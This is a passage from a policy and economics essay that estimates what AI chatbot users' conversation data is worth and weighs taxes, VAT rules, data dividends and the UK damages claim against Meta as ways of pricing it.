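Developers also pay for data made to order. Surge AI and Scale AI recruit people to write, rank and correct models' answers, and Mercor supplies specialists such as doctors and lawyers. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge's revenue had passed $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million at Scale. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) cites a report that Mercor, with annual revenue of $450 million, was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $10 billion.

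AI developers supply much of this revenue, although several of them also receive huge numbers of chats for free. That suggests chats are a poor substitute for expert work. A lawyer, for example, can check the legal points in the tenant's letter. A developer paying for expert work can also choose the task, the worker and the standard of quality.

The prices investors pay for these companies are less informative about the value of data. Mercor's $10 billion valuation was about 22 times its yearly revenue, so it mostly reflected hopes about future profits. When Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale in June 2025, it also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work.

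Ordinary conversation costs much less than expert work. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) paid participants $15 an hour to rate conversations and give their preferences. *PRISM-X* (2026) paid people £12 an hour to talk to four AI models and judge them. These tasks produce the same kinds of data as a chat log or a voting arena, but the participants do them for the money and may not care about the answers.

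Paying people to talk to a chatbot can ruin the data. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) recruited people through advertisements and offered them $1 for a conversation with a chatbot about a political issue. In 59% of the conversations, the person said nothing. The researchers spent $264.35 and got 73 conversations in which the person replied at least twice, or $3.62 each. People who go to ChatGPT for help with their own problems, such as a broken boiler, don't need to be paid to talk.

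Some apps buy data from everyday life. Neon pays people to record their phone calls and sells the recordings for AI training. According to heise online, it pays 15 cents a minute for one side of a call, or 30 cents a minute to each person if both use the app, up to $30 a day. At the lower rate, an hour on the phone earns $9. Like chats, phone calls are private and unscripted, but speech is harder to find online than text, and a recorded voice can identify the speaker. *Would You Share Your Phone Calls With a Company to Make Money?* (Aiello, 2026) reports that Neon reached second place among free apps in Apple's store eight days after its launch in September 2025, so at least some people will evidently sell private conversations for a few dollars.

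### Revenue per user

Reddit earns far more from showing its users ads than from licensing their text. In the second quarter of 2026, its advertising revenue was $5.85 per daily user, or about $23 a year at that rate. Advertising brought in nearly 18 times as much as licences and other products.

OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 (Christakis, 2026, *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*). PPC Land, a trade publication, gives the pilot's price as $60 per thousand views, or 6 cents a view.

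Subscriptions still matter more to most chatbots. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that consumers worldwide spent $14.2 billion on tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot in 2025. If, for illustration, a billion people used them, that would be about $14 each. Most people pay nothing, while a typical $20 monthly subscription comes to $240 a year.

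Revenue overstates what the data is worth, since data is only one of the things that produce it. The data's value is the difference between the company's profit and what it would earn with everything except the data. For chatbot ads, that difference may be small. An advertising firm in the pilot described the format as closer to contextual advertising, which depends on the current subject, than to targeting audiences. OpenAI could show the tenant an ad for a plumber while she asks about her boiler, delete the chat the same evening and still keep the 6 cents, most of which would be payment for her attention.

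### What users say they would accept

In economics, a person's willingness to accept is the smallest payment for which she would give something up, and her willingness to pay is the most she would spend to get or keep it. The best-known figures are for access to a service, and people sometimes mistake them for the value of data.

*Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) reports that the median user wanted about $48 to stop using Facebook for a month. The researchers paid only people who actually stopped. In March 2026 Brynjolfsson and Collis, with a larger team, asked 1,908 American chatbot users, hypothetically, whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for one random amount between $1 and $500. They estimated that users would need $124.50 on average, with a median of $11.48, and 12% of people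 turned down even $500. In July 2025 the average had been $98 and the median $3.39.

These figures measure how much people benefit from chatbots. They also put a ceiling on the value of the data a user would knowingly give in return, because she would stop using chatbots if keeping her data were worth more to her. For the median user, that ceiling is about $138 a year across all AI tools, but her data could be worth far less to her.

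Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, asked 2,416 Americans directly about the value of privacy. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but would demand $80 a month to allow access to it. People wanted considerably more when the researchers reminded them that the data might include health information, which chatbot users often share.

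*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) measured how much users value a promise not to train on their conversations. In June 2026, 1,999 American users of AI assistants each made six choices between two hypothetical subscriptions, with the option of choosing neither. The subscriptions differed in price and in whether the company trained on conversations, let staff read them or put sponsored content in answers. A promise not to train raised the chance that someone would choose a subscription by 3.1 percentage points, and each extra dollar on the monthly price lowered it by about 1 point. The promise was therefore worth about $3 a month (the exact estimate is $2.97).

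Users in the same experiment would pay $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored answers and $11.20 to keep staff from reading their chats. They minded training least, although the amount they would pay to avoid it rose to $4.35 for highly sensitive tasks. Christakis found that every provider he examined reserves the right to let people read conversations, so a company that offers only a training opt-out may not address its users' biggest worry. Nobody in Zou's experiment had to spend money, though, and people often spend less than they say they would.

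People's answers to surveys about sharing data can differ sharply from what they will sell. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, they were unwilling to give a chatbot access to their email, search history or device, even for a subscription worth $200 a month. But Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, easily found 300 people in the United States and Europe to sell their entire ChatGPT history for $5. The average history held 461 conversations over 714 days, so each conversation sold for about a cent. Participants received another $1 for records of which replies they had rated.

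The two results conflict less than they seem to. Karnam and colleagues bought one copy of past chats for research, left out the file with users' profile details and promised to delete the data within three years of the project's end. Tran and colleagues found that consent and the removal of personal details made people more comfortable with sharing, but that who received the data made no detectable difference. The sellers had also chosen to take part in paid online studies, so the $5 doesn't show what people who don't join such studies would have wanted.

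Some buyers base the price on people's time rather than on the value of the data. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected chat histories from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and based the pay on each country's minimum wage. A history from Lagos might be just as useful for training as one from Los Angeles, but a buyer who sets pay by local wages will pay much less for it.

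Small rewards can also change how much people disclose. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on how thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology chose and set up digital wallets. Students who said they cared about privacy readily gave up private data for convenience or a small incentive. The offer of a free pizza made students much more willing to supply their friends' email addresses. Reassuring but irrelevant information about security also made students less cautious. If a chatbot offered a month of extra features in return for training data, many people would probably accept without much thought.

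### Why people ask more than they would pay

In Winegar and Sunstein's study, people wanted 16 times as much to give up their data privacy as they would pay to keep it. They note that this ratio is often about 2 for most goods. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wanted 5.47 times as much to let their information become public as they would pay to protect it.

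Part of the gap seems to arise because people feel a loss of privacy more strongly than an equal gain. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013), shoppers received either a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that did not, and could then swap it for the other. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but only about one in ten of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity.

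A person's budget also limits what she can pay, but not what she can ask for. Some people may object to being asked to pay at all. Sunstein (2018), in *How Much Would You Pay to Use Facebook?*, found that the median person would pay $1 to use Facebook for a month but wanted $59 to stop using it. He suggests that some people gave "protest answers" because they resented paying for something that had been free. Someone who believes that her chats are already hers may similarly refuse to pay a company to leave them alone.

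Uncertainty probably widens the gap further. The tenant doesn't know whether anyone will read her letter or whether a model could repeat her address, so she may want a price high enough to cover a bad outcome if she is selling her data. If she is buying privacy instead, she may doubt that the company's promise is worth much.

Which figure to use depends on who starts with the right to the data. If the company needs the tenant's agreement before it trains, it has to pay at least her selling price. If it can train unless she pays to prevent it, the relevant figure is her buying price. A law that changes the default can therefore make the same chats appear many times more valuable.

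Leaving the training setting on, even when opting out is free, is weak evidence that a user would give her chats away for nothing, because she may not know about the setting. Zou found that about 60% of users didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Knowing the policy also predicted protective steps better than worrying about privacy did.

### When other people's data lowers the price

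Even a well-informed seller can accept too little for her data, because other people's data may already reveal much about her. Economists call the effect of one person's data on other people a data externality. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2022) analyses this effect.

In their model, a platform buys data from people whose characteristics are related. Each person cares about how much the platform learns about her, from whatever source. Her lowest price is therefore:

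lowest price = value she puts on her privacy × share of the information that only her own data adds

Suppose two sisters would each lose privacy worth $100 if a company learned everything about them, and one sister's data reveals 81% of what the company wants to know about the other. If one sells her data, the other has already lost $81 of privacy and will sell her own data for the remaining $19. If each expects the other to sell, the company can buy both sets of data for $38, although the sisters lose privacy worth $200.

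If the company earns $120 from the data, its profit is $82. The sisters are $162 worse off even after being paid, so the three parties together lose $80, although all of them agreed to the sale. A tax authority that looked only at the market would record the $38 the company paid. Acemoglu and his co-authors show that in some cases people would be better off without the market.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan reach a similar result in *The Economics of Social Data* (2022), where an intermediary buys data from consumers and sells it to a firm that uses it to set prices. Because the intermediary pays each consumer only for what her own data adds, it can capture nearly all the value when there are many consumers. It may even remove names from the data and still profit, since a firm can learn what a group will pay without knowing who anyone is, so removing names doesn't fully protect people from how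 companies use group data.

Both models fit advertising and pricing better than they fit training. If a company learns from ten thousand chats what tenants with broken boilers will pay for a heater, it can charge the next tenant more without having seen any of her data. Training on the same chats may simply give her a better letter. Other tenants' chats still reduce what a developer would pay for hers, much as duplicate data reduced the users' Shapley values, but when the chats are used for training, the low price does not leave out a harm to her.

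Chats can also harm people who never used the service, and a price agreed between a user and a company doesn't account for that harm. The tenant's letter names her landlord, who gets no share of any payment and has no setting for opting out. The students who gave away friends' email addresses were also selling something that partly belonged to those friends.

### One year of chats, priced five ways

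The table prices the chats of the hypothetical user in the VAT calculation, whose 1,500 messages a year cost 6 in computing, or 12 with overheads. For simplicity, it treats those two figures as dollars. It also assumes that a subscription costs $20 a month, a paid worker earning $15 an hour needs one minute per message, and one reply in ten carries an advertisement at 6 cents. The last row uses the lowest and highest selling prices from the studies above.

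| Method | Calculation | Value per year | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of serving her | 1,500 replies, without or with overheads | $6 to $12 | What does the company spend on her? |
| Subscription | 12 × $20 | $240 | What would she pay if she bought the service? |
| Replacement by paid workers | 25 hours × $15 | $375 | What would it cost to have someone else write as many messages? |
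| Advertising revenue | 150 views × $0.06 | $9 | What will advertisers pay for her attention? |
| Willingness to accept | Karnam and colleagues: $5 × 365 ÷ 714; Winegar and Sunstein: 12 × $80 | $2.56 to $960 | What would she want in return for her data? |

Estimates of what the data is worth range from $2.56 to $960, a factor of about 375. The $2.56 is a real price, but it comes from people willing to sell researchers a copy of old chats. The $960 is hypothetical and covers continuing access to personal data in general. Zou's figure of about $36 a year is more relevant because it concerns training on chats. However, it measures what users would pay to prevent training, and they would probably ask for more to allow it.

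The replacement cost depends on how much of the data the developer wants to replace and who has to write it. If the developer needed only 3% of this user's messages, about the share of WildChat that researchers kept for the feedback it contained, a worker could produce them in 45 minutes for $11.25. If the messages required a specialist at $85 an hour, all 1,500 would cost $2,125. The advertising figure also depends on how many replies carry an ad, and an ad beside every reply would bring in $90.

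EU VAT law values barter using the company's costs. Neither those costs nor the company's subscription price would change if it deleted every chat as soon as it had replied, so both are prices for the service, not for the data.

None of the five methods measures what a developer would pay for permission to train on these chats, which depends on how much the chats would add to its profits. Reddit's licences are the closest to such a price for ordinary people's writing. They bring in at most $1.32 a year per daily user, assuming they account for all of Reddit's income apart from advertising. The amount per writer is higher, because many of those users read without posting. A developer that paid each of its own users $1.32 a year would be offering about half of what Karnam and colleagues paid for a year of chats.

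## How else could the exchange be taxed or paid for?

VAT would fall on what an AI company supplies to its users. A government could instead tax the users, the company's revenue or the data itself. Users could also seek money for their data, by agreement with the company or in court.

### Income tax on users

In the United States, barter counts as income. In 1979, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) considered a case in which a house painter painted a lawyer's house in return for legal work. It ruled that each had to report the market value of the services they received as income.

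If the tenant got ChatGPT in return for letting OpenAI train on her chats, the value of ChatGPT would be income to her under the same rule. Suppose the service was worth $240 a year, the price of a typical subscription. At a federal income tax rate of 22%, she would owe $52.80. If it was worth only $12, the cost of serving the hypothetical user in the last section, she would owe $2.64.

The IRS does not appear to have tried to collect this tax. A chatbot company often doesn't know a user's legal name, and neither the company nor the user could say what the access was worth. In 2002 the IRS announced that it would not pursue people who used frequent-flyer miles from business travel for private trips, partly because of problems with valuation and timing. Free online accounts raise similar problems, usually over smaller sums.

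There is also a legal argument for not taxing users, because a discount is not normally income for the customer. A supermarket with a loyalty card learns what its members buy and charges them less, and members don't report the savings on their tax returns. A free chatbot could be the same kind of discount, only larger. The argument is weaker for the translator who earns her subscription by rating replies.

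Italy's VAT claim makes it harder to avoid asking whether users should be taxed too. According to Della Valle, the tax scholar Stevanato argues that if Facebook's users receive something of economic value for their consent, Italy should tax them on it as income in kind. To be consistent, the tax authorities would have to check millions of people over trivial sums, which he thinks would paralyse the authorities and be politically embarrassing.

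Each user would owe little tax. The claim against Meta implied a value of about €16.47 per user per year, if Meta had 35 million Italian users. Each user would owe €3.79 a year at 23%, Italy's lowest income tax rate. The state would collect about €133 million a year, but it could easily spend more than €3.79 on finding and billing each person.

Stevanato's argument does not show that the VAT claim is wrong. Governments often exempt small benefits from income tax, and Italy could exempt free accounts while still charging the company VAT. It could also collect the income tax from the company, much as Australia makes employers pay the tax on their employees' fringe benefits. Either way, someone would still have to value the accounts, and a tax on Meta based on that value would differ little from the VAT Italy already wants.

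### Digital services taxes

A digital services tax is a tax on a large company's revenue from certain online activities in a country. According to the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, governments introduced these taxes because multinationals generally pay corporate income tax where they produce, while their users may live elsewhere. Supporters argue that users help create the value. Facebook could not sell advertisers Italians' attention if no Italians used it, and what users post and click on makes the advertising worth more.

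The table combines the Tax Foundation's descriptions with revenue figures from CCIA's *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026). CCIA is an industry group that opposes the taxes, but it took most of its figures from official sources.

| Country | Rate | What the tax covers | Revenue in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2% | Social media, search engines, online marketplaces | $1,245 million |
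| France | 3% | Digital interfaces such as marketplaces, advertising based on user data | $875 million (budget estimate) |
| Italy | 3% | Advertising, marketplaces, transmission of user data | $720 million |
| Spain | 3% | Advertising, intermediation, sale of user data | $463 million |
| Austria | 5% | Advertising | $155 million |

These figures add up to about $3.46 billion, slightly less than CCIA's total of $3.6 billion. Italy's share was €637 million, about 40% more than the year before, after Italy removed the minimum for revenue earned in the country. Its digital services tax brings in about five times as much as the disputed VAT claim against Meta, which averages €127 million a year, and the tax does not depend on whether users pay with data.

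Digital services taxes apply to revenue, so a company owes them even when it makes no profit. At 3%, a company with €100 million of taxable revenue and €10 million of profit pays €3 million, or 30% of its profit. *It's Time to Abandon Digital Services Taxes for a Superior System*, an opinion article in Bloomberg Government, criticizes the taxes for this and adds that companies pass the cost on to customers. There is some evidence that they do. According to La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *I colossi della rete scaricano la digital tax sugli utenti*, Meta announced that from July 2026 it would charge advertisers a "location fee" that depends on where people see the advertisement.

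Supporters reply that multinationals can move their profits. In *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*, written for the campaign group Tax Justice UK, Lacey (2026) argues that companies such as Amazon, Google and Meta use international structures to pay very little tax. Revenue from British users is harder to move abroad than profit.

The United States has opposed the taxes because they fall mostly on American companies. In 2021 the five countries in the table agreed with the United States to repeal their taxes once a global agreement on taxing multinationals took effect. The global agreement never took effect, and the repeal deal lapsed. In June 2026 President Trump threatened an immediate 100% tariff on countries that levy such taxes, according to CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* (2026).

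The EU is nevertheless considering a tax of its own. On 21 November 2026 António Costa, the president of the European Council, proposed a 3% tax to help fund the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. It would apply to companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue and at least €50 million in digital revenue in the EU. The European Commission expects it to raise about €5.9 billion a year (Stanciuc, *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax*, 2026). After a summit later that month, the Commission's president said the idea had "broad support" (The Brussels Times, *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts*, 2026). The proposal is not yet law, and Costa's plan would return the necessary directive to the Council in 2027.

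The existing taxes mostly do not cover AI services. A subscription to ChatGPT is not advertising, a marketplace or a sale of user data. If OpenAI trains on the tenant's chats itself, it earns nothing from transmitting or selling them. EconoFact's *The US* notes that when a service is free to its users, the taxable revenue typically comes from advertising. A free chatbot without advertisements therefore has no revenue to tax, however much its developer learns from the chats.

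Advertisements in ChatGPT are easier to tax. The hypothetical user in the last section brought in $9 of advertising a year, so a 3% tax would be 27 cents. Reddit's licences may also fall within some of the taxes, since Reddit earns money by passing on what its users wrote. The UK tax authority might argue that a chatbot that searches the web is a search engine, though that would be a new use of the term.

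Whether the EU's tax would apply to AI developers that train on chats may depend on its wording. Stanciuc describes Costa's plan as covering the *sale* of user data, while EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026) describes it as covering *monetized* user data. A developer that trains on chats and sells subscriptions to the resulting model doesn't sell the data, but it arguably monetizes it. If the tax covered monetized data, the tax authorities would have to decide how much of the subscription revenue came from the chats. If a developer earned €1 billion from European subscriptions and the authorities attributed 10% of that to users' data, a 3% tax would come to €3 million.

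Stevanato also sees a conflict between these taxes and Italy's VAT claim. The European Commission and the OECD, which hosts international tax negotiations, had likened users to suppliers whom the platform rewards with a service. But he argues that if users have received a proper reward, the platform has not taken any untaxed value out of the country, and only the users' own income in kind remains untaxed.

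This weakens the more emotive argument for digital services taxes, that foreign companies take Italians' data and give nothing back. It weakens the main argument less, because a carmaker that pays its suppliers still earns a profit from their parts, and countries still have to decide who may tax that profit. Users may also have received too little for their data, as the British claim against Meta alleges.

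### Levies on the data itself

A government could tax the data directly, which would avoid having to decide how much revenue comes from it. A bill introduced in the New York Senate in 2021 would have charged companies according to the number of New Yorkers whose data they collected. A company would have paid nothing for the first million people and 5 cents a month for each person above that, with the rate rising in steps to 50 cents for each person above ten million.

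Under the bill, which the legislature did not pass, a company with 15 million consumers in New York would have owed $4.75 million a month. That is $57 million a year, or $3.80 per person, nearly three times what Reddit earns per daily user from sources other than advertising.

A tax authority can check a count of users far more easily than an estimate of what their data is worth. But under a flat charge per user, a company would owe as much for a tenant who asks for one letter as for a programmer who supplies hundreds of corrected answers. If the company had to collect some data about its users anyway, it would also save no tax by collecting less or by leaving their chats out of training. Applying the charge only to people who allow training would at least give the company a reason to consider whether each person's data is worth having.

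Adam Thimmesch's *Transacting in Data* (2016) examines how existing American taxes might treat personal data that people exchange for services. Taxing only exchanges for money favors companies that take data instead, but extending the taxes to data would require a dollar value for every exchange. Omri Marian's *Taxing Data* (2022) argues for taxing data by volume, so that nobody has to price it.

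A tax on chats based on data volume could go wrong, because volume would be a very poor measure of what they are worth. In November 2026 the French National Assembly approved an amendment to the 2027 budget that would charge companies 5.5 cents for each gigabyte they send to users, with the aim of raising €10 billion a year from large streaming and gaming companies (Maci (2026), in *Francia, primo sì alla "tassa sul traffico Internet"*). Volume is a reasonable measure for that tax, because its purpose was to make large platforms contribute to the cost of carrying their traffic.

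If each of a user's 1,500 replies a year takes up 4 kilobytes, they total 6 megabytes, and the French tax on them would be about 0.03 cents. The tax on a 6-gigabyte film would be 33 cents, a thousand times as much, although the company may learn only that someone watched it. The French tax is also based on the data the company sends, while a tax on data as payment would have to be based on the data the user sends.

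A legislature could set different rates for text, sound and video, but that would again require it to estimate the data's value. Even among chats of equal length, an expert's correction may be worth more than a letter similar to thousands already collected. A charge per gigabyte stored would probably lead companies to delete duplicates and old recordings first, which would be good for privacy but raise little money.

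Most proposals for taxing AI have focused on its use. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government for redistribution. Despite its name, the tax would fall on revenue, so a company that never trained on its users' chats would owe as much as one with the same revenue that trained on all of them, and free use would again produce no tax.

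### Paying users directly

The idea of paying people for their data predates ChatGPT. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Glen Weyl and their co-authors observe that companies treat data as capital they own because they collected it. They argue that data should be treated at least partly as the product of users' work, and that paying for this work would give people a reason to supply better data and would spread the gains from AI more widely. Eric Posner and Weyl develop the argument in their book *Radical Markets* (2018).

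Some interaction data is more like labour than the rest. A programmer who explains what is wrong with an agent's code is doing work quite like a paid annotator's. The tenant who asks for a friendlier letter mainly wants the letter, and she would write the same message without payment. A company has little reason to pay for data that people produce anyway, unless they can refuse to share it.

A data dividend would avoid the need to identify work. Everyone would receive a share of a common pool, whatever they contributed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed such a dividend in February 2019, without saying how large it would be or how the state would fund it. The payment is easy to calculate once the pool is known:

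payment per person = pool ÷ number of people who share it

Suppose an AI company has $30 billion in annual revenue and 500 million users who allow training. If it put 5% of its revenue into the pool, each user would get $3 a year. If it put in two thirds, roughly labour's share of income in many economies, each user would get $40 a year, but the company would have only $10 billion left for computing power, staff and everything else. Public money would not provide much more per person. The EU's proposed digital tax would raise about €13 a year for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents.

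Payments this small would not replace anyone's wages, and fees and fraud checks would use up part of them. Supporters can reply that the pool would grow if AI became a larger part of the economy, and that a payment shared by everyone need not reflect what each person's data is worth. The second reply is stronger, but it makes the dividend a way of distributing income. A government could then fund it from any tax, including one on companies that use no personal data.

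People might get more by bargaining together. Arrieta-Ibarra, Posner, Weyl and their co-authors have discussed organisations like trade unions that would negotiate with companies on behalf of users. A union representing the two sisters in the earlier example would have refused the company's $38 offer and held out for the $200 their privacy was worth to them. The company expected to earn only $120 from the data, so it would not have bought it.

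Collective bargaining also helps when users' data overlaps, because a union could charge for what the company would lose if all the tenants withdrew their chats, rather than what it would lose if only one did.

The union's main leverage would be a strike, in which members switched off training together. A strike would work slowly against a company that already has years of chats, but Cursor, which relies on fresh reactions to its Tab model, would notice within hours. The union would need a large share of users, because AI companies can turn to paid workers and synthetic data. Competition law could be another obstacle, since users are not employees and independent sellers who agree on a price can form an illegal cartel.

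### Damages for underpaid data

A UK court may decide what Facebook users should have received for their data. Liza Lovdahl Gormsen, a legal academic, is suing Meta on behalf of more than 46 million people who used Facebook in the UK between February 2016 and October 2023. They are all included unless they opt out. The claim concerns "off-Facebook data", which Meta collected about people's activity on Instagram and on other companies' websites and apps.

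Gormsen alleges that Meta abused a dominant position by making people accept this collection as a condition of using Facebook. Hausfeld's *When "Free" Isn't Free* explains that Gormsen describes the abuse in two ways. Either Meta charged too high a price for Facebook, in data, or it paid too low a price for the data, in access to Facebook. The Court of Appeal's *Meta Platforms Inc & Ors v Gormsen* (2026) illustrates why the two are equivalent. If Meta gave users 50 units of value for data that would have cost it 90 in a competitive market, it underpaid them by 40.

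To find the missing amount, Gormsen's experts plan to use a Nash bargaining model, which predicts how two sides would divide the gain from a deal:

payment = user's loss from sharing + user's bargaining power × (company's gain − user's loss)

Suppose a person's off-Facebook data earned Meta an extra £12 a year and sharing it cost her privacy worth £2. The deal would create a surplus of £10. If both sides had equal power, she would get £2 plus half the surplus, or £7. If she had only a tenth of the power, she would get £3. The court would need evidence for each number. There is some for Meta's extra earnings, because Facebook estimated that it lost about $10 billion after Apple began asking iPhone users in 2021 whether apps could track them.

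The Competition Appeal Tribunal refused to let an earlier version of the claim proceed because of problems with valuation, which Frontier Economics' *Dr Liza Lovdahl Gormsen vs Meta Platforms* calls "significant methodological difficulties". The Tribunal approved a revised version in February 2024.

Meta denies that it is dominant or abused its position. It also says that it would never have paid users, and that no online platform funded by people's attention pays them. If that is right, users would have received no money even without the alleged abuse, so under the ordinary rule for damages they have lost nothing.

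Gormsen responded by adding a claim for "user damages", which depend on what a reasonable buyer would have paid for permission. In an old example, a man takes a horse from a stable, rides it and returns it unharmed. He owes a hire fee even though the owner has lost no money. This measure suits data well, because users also still have the data Meta took. Meta objected that such damages are available only for violations of property rights, and that users had consented to the collection.

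On 29 July 2026 the Court of Appeal allowed the new claim to go to trial. It said data was becoming "a proxy for money". According to Macfarlanes' *You can't take something for nothing*, the court also thought it at least strongly arguable that courts could award user damages in competition cases if other remedies fell short. It did not decide whether Meta owes anything. A ten-week trial is due to begin in October 2028.

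Fountain Court's *The Court of Appeal rejects Meta's attempt to exclude the remedy of user damages from competition law* (2026) puts the claim at about £3 billion. That is £65 each if divided equally among 46 million people, before any legal costs, or roughly £5 a year from 2016 to the trial. A court might find that figure too high or too low, but it would be the first court to decide what a platform should have paid ordinary users for their data.

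An award could also lead to a VAT bill. Valentina Sloane told the tax specialist Andrea Manzini that if the tribunal finds a barter and puts a value on it, the British tax authority would find that "quite difficult" to ignore. As a counterargument, she said that a shop that notices which jumpers its customers look at is collecting valuable data but not bartering with them. Meta is likely to argue that handing over data was simply a condition of signing up.

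The tax authority could not simply apply the UK's 20% rate to the award, which would give £600 million on £3 billion, because damages compensate people for a wrong and are not usually payment for a supply. In the court's example, the 40 units are what Meta failed to give. If the court followed the EU's approach to barter, the taxable amount would be closer to the 50 units that Meta was prepared to spend. The more money Meta had to pay for the data, the harder it would be to argue that users had given the same data in return for their accounts.

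The tribunal's findings about Facebook's terms may matter more for VAT than its figure. To win, Gormsen has to show that users could not get Facebook without giving up their data. Such a finding would also help a tax authority prove a direct link between the data and the service.

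## How would a price on data change what AI companies do?

If tax authorities, legislators or courts put a price on users' data, AI companies will look for ways to pay less. They could charge for access, collect less data, or rewrite their terms so that the price no longer applies. Their choice will depend on what a free user is worth to them and on how the rule defines a payment.

### A free tier before and after VAT

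A free user can benefit an AI company in two ways. She may later subscribe or look at advertisements, and her chats may help the company build better models. If a is the monthly value of the subscriptions and advertising, d is the value of her data and c is the cost of serving her, then:

surplus per user = a + d − c

Suppose that a is €1.20, d is €1.00 and c is €2.00. The company gains €0.20 a month from each free user. If Italy charges VAT on the exchange and uses the company's costs as the taxable amount, the tax is 22% of €2.00, or €0.44, and the company loses €0.24 a month on each free user.

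| Response | Calculation | Monthly result per user |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the tax and change nothing | 1.20 + 1.00 − 2.00 − 0.44 | −€0.24 |
| Charge her €0.54, including VAT | −0.24 + 0.54 ÷ 1.22 | +€0.20, if nobody leaves |
| Cut the cost of serving her to €1.64 | 1.20 + 1.00 − 1.64 × 1.22 | +€0.20, if a and d stay the same |
| Stop training on her chats | 1.20 − 2.00 | −€0.80 |
| Change the terms so that no VAT arises | 1.20 + 1.00 − 2.00 | +€0.20 |

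Many people who use a free service will not enter their card details to pay any fee, even one of 54 cents. Cutting costs works only if the company makes each answer cheaper, for example by using a smaller model. If it instead halves the number of messages the user can send, and a, d and c all halve too, the loss shrinks to €0.12 but never becomes a gain.

With VAT alone, this company would keep training, because stopping would save it €0.44 in tax but give up data worth €1.00. The decision changes when the data is worth less than the tax. If advertising and subscriptions brought in €2.10 per user and the data was worth €0.30, the company would lose €0.04 per user if it trained and paid VAT, and make €0.10 if it didn't train. This assumes that the advertisements don't depend on the user's personal data, as Facebook's do. A tax on the exchange is therefore most likely to keep chats out of training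 when a company can fund its free tier without the data.

### What the VAT test rewards

Changing the terms is the most attractive response in the table because it costs the company nothing. Under the EU VAT Committee's guideline, there is no direct link between data and a service if every user gets the service on the same conditions, regardless of how much data they provide. A company can meet that test either by letting every user refuse training without losing anything, as ChatGPT does, or by requiring every user to allow training. It risks VAT if it removes functions for users who refuse or charges them a fee.

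The two uniform products earn the company different amounts. If refusing is free, each user who refuses costs the company €1.00 of data, so with a share r of users refusing:

average surplus = 0.20 − r × 1.00

The company still makes €0.10 per user at 10%, breaks even at 20% and loses €0.10 at 30%. If it makes training compulsory, it keeps the full €0.20 from everyone who stays. A company that expects many refusals might otherwise have offered a paid version without training, but the VAT test makes that riskier than offering no choice.

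Compulsory terms might not avoid the tax. Italy argues that the data Facebook's users provide counts as payment because they had to accept its terms. If a court agrees, a company that makes training compulsory will be among the easiest to tax. Unless that happens, a company that follows the Committee's guideline has a tax reason to prefer take-it-or-leave-it terms to a choice with a price attached.

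Lawyers are already advising clients on how to design their products. Ashurst recommends separating data choices from functions where feasible, and not giving more features to users who complete their profiles or accept tracking across apps. It also advises companies to document any technical reasons for having to reduce a function. Alvarez & Marsal says "data-for-features" products and app stores that track people across apps are the most likely to owe VAT.

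Google could follow this advice in the Gemini app by separating the setting that saves a user's history from the one that allows training. The tenant with the broken boiler could then keep her chats without letting Google train on them. But the advice doesn't require companies to give users a choice about training, so Google could also follow it by training on everyone's chats and letting everyone keep their history.

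Privacy law makes it harder for AI companies in the EU to require users to let them train on their data, because people must usually be able to refuse uses of their data that a service does not need. A company may sometimes charge those who refuse an appropriate fee, but VAT discourages this because the fee is also the best evidence a tax authority could have that other users pay with data.

A company can satisfy both by letting people refuse training at no cost. Its profit then depends on keeping refusals low, which gives it a strong reason to leave training on by default and put the setting deep in a menu. In the example, it needs to keep refusals below 20%. Neither VAT nor the direct-link test penalises an obscure setting, so regulators would have to address it under privacy and consumer law.

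Consumer law also conflicts with the tax advice over wording. Ashurst suggests removing language that presents data as payment, whereas Advocate General Medina would stop companies from calling a service free when users pay with data. A company that told users frankly about the exchange would support Italy's argument that they pay with data. Companies will probably avoid mentioning price, as Facebook did when it replaced "free" with "quick and easy".

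### What free users cost and bring in

OpenAI is the best-documented AI company, but its figures are still incomplete. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in June 2026, about 50 million of them paying, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). By the end of August it had passed 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

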